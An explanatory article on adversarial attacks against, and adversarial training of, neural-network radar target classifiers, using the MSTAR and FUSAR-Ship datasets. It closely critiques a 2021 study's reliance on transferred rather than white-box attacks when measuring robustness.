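# Adversarial training of radar target classifiers on SAR images and range profiles

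## Radar target classifiers, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of a computer to identify the type of an object in sensor data. For radar, the data usually come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along a flight path into a two-dimensional image and works at night and through cloud. The classifier is now usually a neural network, which takes a small image of one vehicle or ship and returns a type, such as T72 tank or BTR70 personnel carrier. Some classifiers instead use a one-dimensional profile of echo strength against distance. The best networks correctly identify nearly every vehicle in the usual test set, but a very small change to the image, chosen with knowledge of the network, can make most of those answers wrong. Adversarial training, the best-known countermeasure, applies such changes to the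 training images so that the network learns to classify the altered images correctly.

### From echoes to an image

One axis of a SAR image is range, the distance from the radar, which is calculated from the time an echo takes to return. The other is azimuth, or cross-range, the position along the flight path. Azimuth is much harder to measure because fine resolution requires an antenna that is very long compared with the wavelength. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives the example of a satellite operating at a wavelength of about 5 cm, which would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long for a resolution of 10 metres. Radar engineers instead use a short antenna on a moving aircraft to record echoes at many positions. A computer corrects for the changing distance to the target and adds the echoes together, simulating one long antenna. Doerry and Dickey's *What is Synthetic Aperture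 Radar (SAR)?* also describes the process in terms of Doppler shift. Echoes from reflectors ahead of the aircraft return at a slightly higher frequency than the transmitted signal, and echoes from those behind it return at a slightly lower one, so the frequency of an echo gives the position of its source along the track.

The smallest distance a radar can resolve in range is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the pulse. In cross-range it is c/(4f·sin(φ/2)), where f is the centre frequency and φ is the angle through which the line of sight turns while the radar collects echoes. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists a centre frequency of 9.6 GHz, a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz and an angle of 0.051 radians (about 3°) for MSTAR, the dataset used in most of the research on this subject. These values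 give a resolution of roughly 0.25 by 0.31 metres, near the nominal one foot, so a seven-metre tank spans perhaps 25 cells. Each cell holds many small reflectors whose echoes interfere, producing a grain called speckle across the whole image.

A vehicle's image depends strongly on the direction from which the radar looks. Most of the energy comes back from a few corners, edges and flat plates, and some of these are bright only over a narrow range of angles. According to the scattering formula in Peng and colleagues, the return from a straight edge two metres long fades from full strength to nothing within half a degree at MSTAR's wavelength of 3 cm. The pattern of bright points on a tank therefore changes far more as the tank turns than its outline in a photograph would. The vehicle also casts a dark radar shadow, which lengthens as the radar looks from lower down. Fein-Ashley, Ye and colleagues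 (2023), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, count this dependence on viewing geometry among the main difficulties of the field. In practice, a classifier needs training images from all round the vehicle.

### The MSTAR dataset

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public set of SAR images of ground vehicles from the 1990s. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the collection, which used an airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories in X-band (8 to 12 GHz) at one-foot resolution. Most experiments use the same ten vehicle types and the same split, with training images taken at a depression angle (the radar's viewing angle below the horizontal) of 17° and test images at 15°.

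| Vehicle | Kind | Training images (17°) | Test images (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | self-propelled artillery | 299 | 274 |
| BMP2 | armoured personnel carrier | 233 | 195 |
| BRDM2 | armoured personnel carrier | 298 | 274 |
| BTR60 | armoured personnel carrier | 256 | 195 |
| BTR70 | armoured personnel carrier | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | bulldozer | 299 | 274 |
| T62 | tank | 299 | 273 |
| T72 | tank | 232 | 196 |
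| ZIL131 | truck | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU234 | air defence unit | 299 | 274 |
| Total | | 2,747 | 2,425 |

This is an easy test. Peng and colleagues list one serial number for each type, so the test images show the same ten physical vehicles as the training images, from two degrees lower. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, add that the vehicles sit on grass in the centre of the frame and that most of the public images come from one location. They also report that the background correlates with the vehicle type, so a network can identify vehicles partly by recognizing the ground. They put the best accuracy near 99% and consider the set saturated, though more than half of SAR recognition studies still rely on it. Their replacement has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types in five scenes, and methods that did well on older sets perform poorly on it when the viewing angle or the scene changes.

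Even the ordinary accuracy of an undefended network varies from paper to paper. Peng and colleagues got between 96.3% and 98.1% from eight networks, while Fein-Ashley and colleagues got between 90.3% and 99.1% from five. Both groups tested ResNet50, a common image network, which scored 96.4% in the first paper and 90.3% in the second. Fein-Ashley and colleagues also report 27,000 MSTAR training images, about ten times the standard number, so the two groups evidently trained their networks differently. A six-point gap between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the methods they propose.

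The size of the test set also limits comparisons. An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.75 and n = 2,425, the standard error is 0.0088, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) is about ±1.7 percentage points, or 42 images. At 98% accuracy on the same test set, the interval shrinks to ±0.6 points. For a single vehicle type with 195 test images and 75% accuracy, it is ±6 points. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent images, whereas neighbouring MSTAR images show the same vehicle in nearly the same pose. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs.

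The second dataset common in this research is FUSAR-Ship, which contains 5,243 satellite images of ships and other objects at sea. Liu and colleagues describe its classes as badly unbalanced. Researchers each choose their own subset of the classes, so there is no agreed split like MSTAR's.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

Take a classifier f, an image x and its true type y. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y although δ is small. "Small" needs a measure and a limit, and the limit is the perturbation budget, ε. The common measures are these:

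- L∞, the largest change to any single pixel: max |δᵢ|. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- L2, the overall length of the change: √(Σ δᵢ²). The attacker may spread it thinly or spend it on a few pixels.
- L0, the number of pixels that change at all, by whatever amount.

Most of the experiments measure perturbations in L∞. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budget of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by up to 0.031. A budget in one measure does not convert directly to another. Networks for MSTAR often take the central 88 × 88 pixels of each image, and changing all 7,744 by 0.031 gives an L2 length of about 2.8.

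Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple account of why such small changes work. Suppose that the network's score were a plain weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, each in the direction that its weight favours, shifts the score by ε·m·n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are of similar size they typically shift the score by only about ε·m·√n. For 7,744 pixels the chosen pattern is then 88 times as effective as noise. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them, and they built an attack on that assumption. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

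x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, a measure of the network's error that training tries to reduce, and θ is the set of network weights. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights instead.

Because the loss does not really rise in a straight line, one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

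x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection applied after each step. It returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The run usually begins at a random point within the budget. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how close PGD comes to the worst change the budget allows. They took a handful of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and restarted the attack 100,000 times on each. The runs ended at many different points but at nearly the same loss, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not raise the loss much further. A radar network could behave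 differently, since these tests used only digits and photographs.

All of this assumes an attacker who can edit the image after the radar has made it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, grant that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a network that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. That inference is weaker for radar than for photographs. An attacker who can only add or remove reflectors on the ground may be unable to produce the required pixel pattern, but may produce bright spots far outside any pixel budget.

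### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes within the budget, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low under that change. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximization, and one training step runs as follows.

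1. Draw a batch of training images with their true labels.
2. Shift the pixels of each image at random within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and project. Repeat this K times.
4. Put the altered images through the network and compute the loss against the original labels, on the assumption that a change within the budget leaves a T72 a T72.
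5. Hold the images fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights so that this loss falls.
6. Discard the altered images. The next batch needs new ones, since the network has changed.

Each training step needs K + 1 gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, so training took about eight times as much computation. Danskin's theorem justifies step 5 by showing that the gradient at the worst-case image is also a valid descent direction for the min–max problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

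Two variants are common. TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), trains on the clean images and adds a weighted penalty. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives this penalty as the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the network's outputs for the clean and the altered image. Fast single-step training replaces the K small steps with one FGSM step. Goodfellow and colleagues did much the same in 2014, giving equal weight to the loss on clean and on altered images.

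Adversarial training with single-step FGSM examples takes little compute, but its results can mislead. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or above, so noise is a poor substitute. But the 17.9% was measured against the same attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget had no resistance to PGD, because they had fitted the narrow set of images that one step produces.

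Adversarial training also requires more network capacity and more data than ordinary training. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, though the same networks learned well from clean images. Networks for SAR can be small. AConvNet, which was designed for this task, has about 300,000 weights, against 23.5 million in ResNet50. Training sets are small too, with 2,747 images in MSTAR against 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (2021) notes that robust classification takes considerably more data than ordinary classification. The same paper reports that adversarial training lowered a ResNet18 network's accuracy on the unchanged MSTAR test images from 97.65% to 86.23%, or about 277 more errors on 2,425 images.

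### Which attack measured the gain

A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. The attacker's knowledge makes the largest difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network under test, including its weights, and computes gradients on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another network and hopes they also fool the one under test. They often do, but they usually cause less damage than a white-box attack.

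In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack depended heavily on which network the adversarial examples were computed on. The network classified 87.3% of unchanged images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, seven-step PGD examples from an undefended copy lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, while examples from a second network with the same adversarial training lowered it to 64.2%. White-box attacks, computed on the network itself, lowered it to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Testing only with examples from the undefended copy would have given a robustness estimate nearly double the white-box figure.

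An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with knowledge of all its parts. If the defence filters the image first, the attacker computes gradients through the filter or an approximation to it; if it adds random noise, the attacker averages over many draws of the noise. Carlini and colleagues regard this as the only evaluation that counts for much, following the principle from cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system. Their main worry is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. The defence looks strong because gradient-based attacks fail, but an attacker who uses a transferred attack, a different loss or no gradients at all still succeeds. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to break thirteen published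 defences, although the inventors of those defences had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

Plain adversarial training adds no component at test time that an attack would have to get around, so white-box PGD with enough steps and several restarts is already a serious test of robustness. Including a different kind of attack still helps, because training against PGD can overfit the network to PGD.

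### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would measure the worst case, counting an image only if no allowed change produces an error.

Worst-case robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because δ = 0 lies within every budget, so an image that the network misclassifies when clean is also misclassified in the worst case. Nor can worst-case robust accuracy rise as ε grows, because a larger budget, such as 8/255, includes every change allowed by a smaller one, such as 4/255.

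Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a real attack finds only some of the harmful changes. Tables sometimes show a network doing better under attack than on clean images, or better at a larger budget than at a smaller one on the same test images. In both cases, the attack missed harmful changes that it was allowed to make. The defence may still be good, but these results don't establish how good it is. Part of the remedy is to score each image separately and count it as an error if the network misclassifies it either unchanged or under any of the attacks tried.

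Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks of this sort. Many-step attacks should beat single-step ones, white-box attacks should beat transferred ones, and a large enough budget should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. On MSTAR, this must happen by a budget of 0.5 on pixels from 0 to 1, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network then gives every image the same label, so it can be right about at most one vehicle type, or 274 of the 2,425 images (11.3%).

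Some radar papers report a fooling rate instead of robust accuracy. The fooling rate is the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies, so on the same images it equals 100% minus robust accuracy. But Peng and colleagues, for example, compute theirs on 1,000 test images that all eight of their networks classify correctly when clean. Clean accuracy on that subset is therefore 100%, and their fooling rates cannot be compared directly with accuracies over the full 2,425 test images.

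### Early radar work, and a confusing name

Adversarial training reached radar recognition by 2018, when Goodwin, Brown and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on 715,000 simulated SAR images of simple shapes such as cones and cylinders (*Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*). They applied the FGSM change to the raw radar signal, before image formation, reasoning that an attacker would have to act there. Accuracy fell from 0.896 to 0.871. They measured robustness as the size of the smallest image change that altered the network's answer, relative to the image as a whole. This measure rose from 0.0201 to 0.0213, with an uncertainty of 0.0011 on each figure, so the gain is barely distinguishable from noise. The gain may be small because they trained on changes to the signal but tested on changes to the image. Peng and colleagues recount that the first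 studies of attacks on measured SAR images borrowed their methods from photography. Those studies found that adversarial examples transfer well between SAR networks, that more complex networks are more vulnerable, and that the wrong answers for MSTAR vehicles fall mostly into a few types. In October 2021, *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* still counted only a handful of studies of such attacks.

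Searches for this work also return many unrelated radar papers that use "adversarial training" or "adversarial learning" for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The adversary in a GAN is the other network, and nobody is attacking the classifier. Goodwin and colleagues call their FGSM training "adversarial learning" and, a few paragraphs later, say they plan to use GANs as well. Titles can also mislead. *Robust SAR Automatic Target Recognition Via Adversarial Learning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2021) is about recognizing targets in noisy images, not resisting deliberately chosen changes. A paper on adversarial training in the sense used here will state a budget or some other limit on the attacker and report how the classifier performs under attack.

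## The 2021 comparison of defences on MSTAR and its use of transferred attacks

In October 2021, Yanjie Xu, Hao Sun and colleagues published *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, which compares six defences on MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship. Plain adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 2.02% to 79.13%, and the best combination of methods reached 95.38%. Xu and colleagues computed all their adversarial examples on the undefended network and then gave the same images to the defended ones, so only the 2.02% comes from a white-box attack. The two higher figures, which would be remarkable for white-box attacks, come from transferred attacks.

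### Networks, attacks and defences

Xu and colleagues first tested nine undefended networks on MSTAR. The networks classified between 95.0% and 99.8% of clean images correctly, but PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of every network to 2.31% or less. AConvNet, the small network designed for SAR, had both the highest clean accuracy (99.79%) and the lowest accuracy under attack (0.12%, or three of 2,425 images).

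The defence experiments all use ResNet18, which is smaller than ResNet50. For MSTAR, Xu and colleagues kept the usual split by depression angle. For FUSAR-Ship, they chose four classes (bulk carriers, cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers), with 334 training images and only 86 test images. Each FUSAR-Ship test image therefore accounts for 1.16 percentage points of accuracy, and a network that classified every image as a cargo ship would be 37.2% accurate.

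The comparison used nine attacks. FGSM and PGD are already familiar, and Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that alters the network's classification. SparseFool and Sparse-RS alter only a few pixels. Square Attack and HopSkipJump need no gradients, because they query a network repeatedly and use its outputs to guide the search.

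The comparison also ran PGD with budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 in L∞, 0.25 and 0.5 in L2, and 7.84 and 12 in L1, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The L2 budgets have larger values than the L∞ ones but allow much less overall change. Changing every pixel of a 128 × 128 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 4.0, eight times the larger L2 budget.

Three of the defences, plain adversarial training, TRADES and fast single-step adversarial training, need labels. The other three, RoCL, ACL and the new method UACL, apply adversarial changes during a label-free pretraining stage. Xu and colleagues also tested UACL followed by TRADES or by fast adversarial training. SimCLR and BYOL, two pretraining methods with no adversarial component, served as controls.

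### How UACL works

Adversarial training needs labels because the attack raises the classification loss, which depends on the true type. Unsupervised adversarial contrastive learning (UACL) instead attacks the network's representation of the image, which is the list of numbers the network computes before classifying it. If a small change to the image changes these numbers a lot, the classification is likely to change too.

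The method trains two networks side by side. The online network, q, has weights θ, which training adjusts directly. The target network, f, has weights ξ, which follow θ slowly. Each turns an image into 256 numbers. The loss is the squared distance between the two outputs after scaling both to length 1:

d = ‖ f/‖f‖ − q/‖q‖ ‖² = 2 − 2·cos(f, q)

It is 0 when the outputs point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. One training step runs as follows.

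1. Take an image x without its label and make a copy t(x) by random cropping, flipping, blurring and colour distortion.
2. Pass t(x) through the target network to obtain f(t(x)).
3. Change the original x in small PGD steps, within the budget, so that q(x + δ) moves as far as possible from f(t(x)).
4. Hold the changed image fixed and adjust θ so that q(x + δ) moves back towards f(t(x)).
5. Update the target network by ξ ← 0.99ξ + 0.01θ.

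This is the min–max problem of adversarial training with d in place of the classification loss. After 200 passes through the data, Xu and colleagues keep only the online network's encoder (a ResNet18 without its last layer), add a classification layer and fine-tune the result on labelled images.

Kim, Tack and Hwang proposed RoCL for ordinary images in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). Like UACL, it pulls the representations of an image and its adversarial version together, but it also pushes those of different images apart. ACL makes two ordinary and two adversarial copies of each image and matches each pair separately. UACL, like BYOL, doesn't push different images apart, which saves time. Pretraining UACL on MSTAR took 17.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 25.0 for RoCL and 29.2 for ACL.

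The fine-tuning stage is a reason for doubt because it uses clean images and the ordinary classification loss, and it changes every weight in the network. Its 100 passes in batches of 16 make about 17,000 updates, none of which trains the network to resist attack. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also combined robust pretraining with later fine-tuning, but its procedure could make the fine-tuning adversarial too. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) addresses the open question of how much robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning. In its tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, RoCL with ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer scored 79.90% on clean images, 39.54% under PGD and 28.38% under AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks. On MSTAR, Xu and colleagues report 80.73% for RoCL under PGD. The gap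 is large, although it proves nothing by itself because the datasets are very different.

### Results with all the labels

The table gives accuracy on MSTAR in per cent. The last column is for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Training | Clean | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | PGD, L∞ 16/255 | PGD, L2 0.5 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.65 | 2.02 | 1.86 | 17.53 | 14.85 |
| SimCLR (no defence) | 99.38 | 22.93 | 2.27 | 93.15 | 93.57 |
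| BYOL (no defence) | 99.51 | 29.15 | 4.99 | 93.24 | 97.20 |
| Adversarial training | 86.23 | 79.13 | 69.98 | 84.33 | 84.91 |
| TRADES | 90.85 | 80.87 | 66.02 | 88.45 | 89.24 |
| Fast adversarial training | 86.02 | 84.41 | 82.06 | 84.49 | 83.67 |
| RoCL | 92.43 | 80.73 | 65.40 | 90.29 | 90.38 |
| ACL | 95.34 | 74.43 | 51.88 | 83.59 | 80.62 |
| UACL | 95.09 | 80.92 | 60.74 | 93.36 | 93.20 |
| UACL + TRADES | 90.02 | 87.88 | 84.91 | 89.53 | 89.65 |
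| UACL + fast adversarial training | 96.99 | 95.38 | 92.16 | 96.66 | 96.82 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that UACL matches the supervised defences under attack and loses much less clean accuracy. The second claim is well supported. UACL loses 2.56 points, TRADES 6.80 and plain adversarial training 11.42, and error bars of up to 1.6 points are too small to change that order.

Whether the first half holds depends on the column. Xu and colleagues describe UACL as an improvement on TRADES of 4.24 points on clean images and 0.05 points under PGD, but 0.05 points is about one image out of 2,425. At 16/255, UACL scores lower than every other single defence except ACL. Under Auto-PGD at the standard setting, it scores 76.33%, below the 79.84% of plain adversarial training, a gap several times the error bars. Such changes in ranking are not unusual. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found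 on CIFAR-10 that the ranking of two defences can change with the budget or the number of attack steps.

The combination of UACL and fast adversarial training is harder to explain. Fast training alone gives 86.02% accuracy on clean images, and UACL pretraining raises this by 11 points. The same pretraining before TRADES slightly lowers clean accuracy, from 90.85% to 90.02%. Chen and colleagues found that robust pretraining added 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 3.83 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The combination may work well on MSTAR, or the single-step training may have failed in the way Mądry and colleagues described, with the network fitting the one-step examples and little else. Such a network could keep high clean accuracy and pass a test with adversarial images made for another network, but still lose most of its accuracy under PGD computed on itself.

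The tables contain a few errors, so their figures call for some caution. ACL's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is 74.43% in two tables and 34.43% in a third. If the 51.88% reported at twice the budget is correct, 74.43% must be the right figure, but Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) later copied 34.43% into *FACTUAL*. For the undefended networks on FUSAR-Ship, the Square Attack column repeats the clean accuracies, and the HopSkipJump column repeats the PGD column for eight of the nine networks.

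The error bars are hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues don't define them, and on MSTAR they give the same value for every DeepFool result (±0.09) and every SparseFool result (±1.46). Most of the MSTAR accuracies equal a whole number divided by 2,425, as a single run would give but an average over several runs usually would not.

### Training with a tenth of the labels

Labelled radar images are scarce, so Xu and colleagues repeated the MSTAR comparison with 10% of the labels, or about 27 images for each vehicle type.

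| Training, 10% of labels | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.15 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial training | 42.76 | 42.64 | 42.72 |
| TRADES | 40.87 | 37.77 | 37.90 |
| Fast adversarial training | 41.24 | 40.99 | 41.03 |
| RoCL | 63.42 | 62.02 | 61.77 |
| ACL | 68.20 | 47.90 | 45.18 |
| UACL | 64.45 | 62.35 | 61.28 |

The clean column is the most informative. With few labels, plain adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 34 points, up from 11, and the resulting network misidentifies more than half of the unaltered vehicles. UACL's loss also grows, from less than 3 points to nearly 13. These losses don't depend on how the attack was computed. They fit the claim that robust classification takes more data than ordinary classification, and suggest that 2,747 images may already be few for the purpose.

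The label-free methods beat adversarial training by about 20 points, too much for noise in the test set to explain, but the gap may come from extra data rather than from the methods themselves. If pretraining used all 2,747 images without their labels, which is the natural reading, RoCL, ACL and UACL were trained on ten times as many images as the supervised defences. That advantage is fair in practice, since unlabelled images are cheaper. But the test omits SimCLR and BYOL, so it can't separate the benefit of adversarial pretraining from the benefit of any pretraining. The table also has no error bars, and with 27 images per type, a different random tenth could shift the results noticeably. UACL and RoCL are too close to rank.

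The adversarially trained model is almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. Under PGD at 8/255 it classifies three fewer of the 2,425 images correctly than it does without an attack, and at 16/255 only one fewer. All three supervised defences are slightly more accurate at 16/255 than at 8/255, whereas a working white-box attack would have made all three much less accurate.

### The source of the adversarial examples

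Xu and colleagues give the explanation at the end of a paragraph on learning rates and hardware, where they note that "all experimental adversarial examples were crafted to attack the standard classifier". They did this to keep the measurement uniform and because the standard model is widely used. The choice has some merit, since every defence is then tested on the same images. But elsewhere they list PGD among white-box attacks and define robust accuracy as accuracy in the worst case, so readers who go straight to the tables will take the figures as worst-case accuracy under white-box attack.

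Xu and colleagues warn that many defences give a false sense of robustness, citing *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training was not among the seven, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. This gives some reassurance about adversarial training as a method, but not about particular networks that nobody has attacked directly.

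The defended networks should be compared with an undefended network other than the one the adversarial examples were made for. SimCLR and BYOL come close to being such networks, and their accuracy on the transferred images at 8/255 is 22.93% and 29.15%. UACL's gain over BYOL is about 52 points. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 78.90 points because they compare UACL with the standard network, which the examples were made for and which scores only 2.02%. A second ordinary ResNet18 trained from different random starting weights would have been an even cleaner control, but they did not include one.

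The comparison with BYOL is probably the most useful in the paper. Both methods use two networks, with the weights of one trailing the other's, and neither pushes the representations of different images apart. The main difference is that UACL uses adversarial examples. On the same transferred images, UACL's accuracy is 80.92% at 8/255 and 60.74% at 16/255, compared with 29.15% and 4.99% for BYOL. Some effect of adversarial pretraining evidently survived the fine-tuning. In the L2 column and under Carlini–Wagner, however, UACL does no better than BYOL, which has no defence.

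Errors on clean images also distort the comparison. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends that transfer tests use only images that every network under comparison classifies correctly before the attack. Xu and colleagues counted all test images. Adversarial training misclassified 13.77% of them when they were clean and 20.87% under PGD, so the attack added about 7 percentage points, compared with about 14 for UACL. By this measure, plain adversarial training resisted the transferred attack better than UACL, whose advantage lies in its clean accuracy.

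### Signs of a weak or transferred attack in a results table

A reader could have suspected all this from the numbers alone. The clearest sign is that BYOL, an undefended network, appears robust. It scores 97.20% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, higher than every defence in the table, while the standard network scores 14.85%. Xu and colleagues take such results as a sign that unlabelled data can improve robustness. A simpler explanation is that Carlini–Wagner makes the smallest change that moves an image across one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is in a different place.

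HopSkipJump also works close to the decision boundary, and it leaves the combined defence at its clean accuracy of 96.99%. Accuracy with adversarial training drops from 86.23% to 86.10%, a difference of three images. An attack that could query these networks directly would probably find more errors.

Another clue is that RoCL's accuracy doesn't fall as the attack budget grows. Under L2 attacks, it scores 88.16% at a budget of 0.25 and 90.29% at 0.5. The rise is weak evidence because the error bars (±1.33 and ±0.90) just overlap. The lack of a fall is stronger evidence, since the same doubling of the budget cut the standard network's accuracy from 62.60% to 17.53%. When the attacker optimizes a change for another network, making it larger may only move the input further in a direction that doesn't affect RoCL.

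Scores above clean accuracy are a more extreme version of this. The combined defence reaches 97.03% under both L1 budgets, against 96.99% on clean images. The difference is one image, which is too small to support an argument, but the scores do show that the L1 attack had essentially no effect.

The clearest case is FUSAR-Ship, where adversarial training scores 60.47% (52 of 86 images) on clean images, under all six PGD budgets and under each of the other eight attacks. With so few images, the accuracy is uncertain by about ±10 points, so the set can't rank the defences, most of which score between 59% and 70% on clean images. But sampling error can't explain why none of the fourteen attacks changes the score by even one image. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that iterative attacks reduced accuracy to zero as the budget grew.

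The height of a flat curve shows whether the attack had no effect at any budget, as on FUSAR-Ship, or already fooled the network on nearly every image at the smallest budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports the second case for medical image networks, where the success rate of white-box attacks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255.

One-step attacks that beat many-step attacks are a further warning sign. ACL on FUSAR-Ship keeps 56.98% accuracy under PGD but only 26.74% under FGSM, a difference of 26 images out of 86 and far outside the error bars. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also does much more damage than PGD, leaving 30.23%. In a white-box test, either result would mean that PGD had got stuck. With transferred images, a more ordinary explanation is that many steps can fit the change too closely to the network it was computed on. *Transferable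 Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* (2025) similarly found on MSTAR that success against other networks levelled off or fell slightly after about 20 steps.

Athalye and colleagues list several of these patterns as symptoms of masked gradients. In the tables of Xu and colleagues, they can't be evidence of masking, because the attacks never used the defended networks' gradients. The patterns show that an attack was poor, but finding the cause requires running the attack again and watching it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) offers six automatic checks that detect when a gradient attack has failed to optimize, along with a procedure for fixing the attack.

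### What a transferred attack can establish

The experiments do show that these defences protect against an attacker who has an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same images and knows nothing of the defence. Such an attacker is plausible for radar, because an enemy is unlikely to have the classifier's weights but could train a network on MSTAR, which is public. Attacks also do not always transfer well between SAR networks. In the 2025 study of targeted attacks, images computed on one MSTAR network at 16/255 fooled an undefended AlexNet only 14.9% to 17.9% of the time, although targeted attacks are harder because they must produce one particular wrong answer.

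Carlini and colleagues nevertheless call robustness to an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum, and it does not establish robustness to stronger attacks. Even without access to the defended network, an attacker could do better than the attack Xu and colleagues used. Carlini and colleagues recommend computing transferred examples on a network as similar as possible to the defended one, on an adversarially trained network, or on several networks at once. Xu and colleagues sensibly used a network with the same architecture and training data, but they did not try computing the examples on a defended network. For Mądry and colleagues, the choice between an undefended and a defended source network made a difference of more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 with transferred attacks alone.

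The figures for the defended networks are therefore upper limits on worst-case accuracy, and probably loose ones. They don't show that UACL is as robust as TRADES, that the combined defence would stay near 95%, or even that the order of the methods would hold. A white-box attack could affect the methods quite differently, because plain adversarial training trains the network on attacks against itself until the last update, while UACL stops before fine-tuning begins. I would guess that UACL would lose more accuracy, but the experiments don't settle this.

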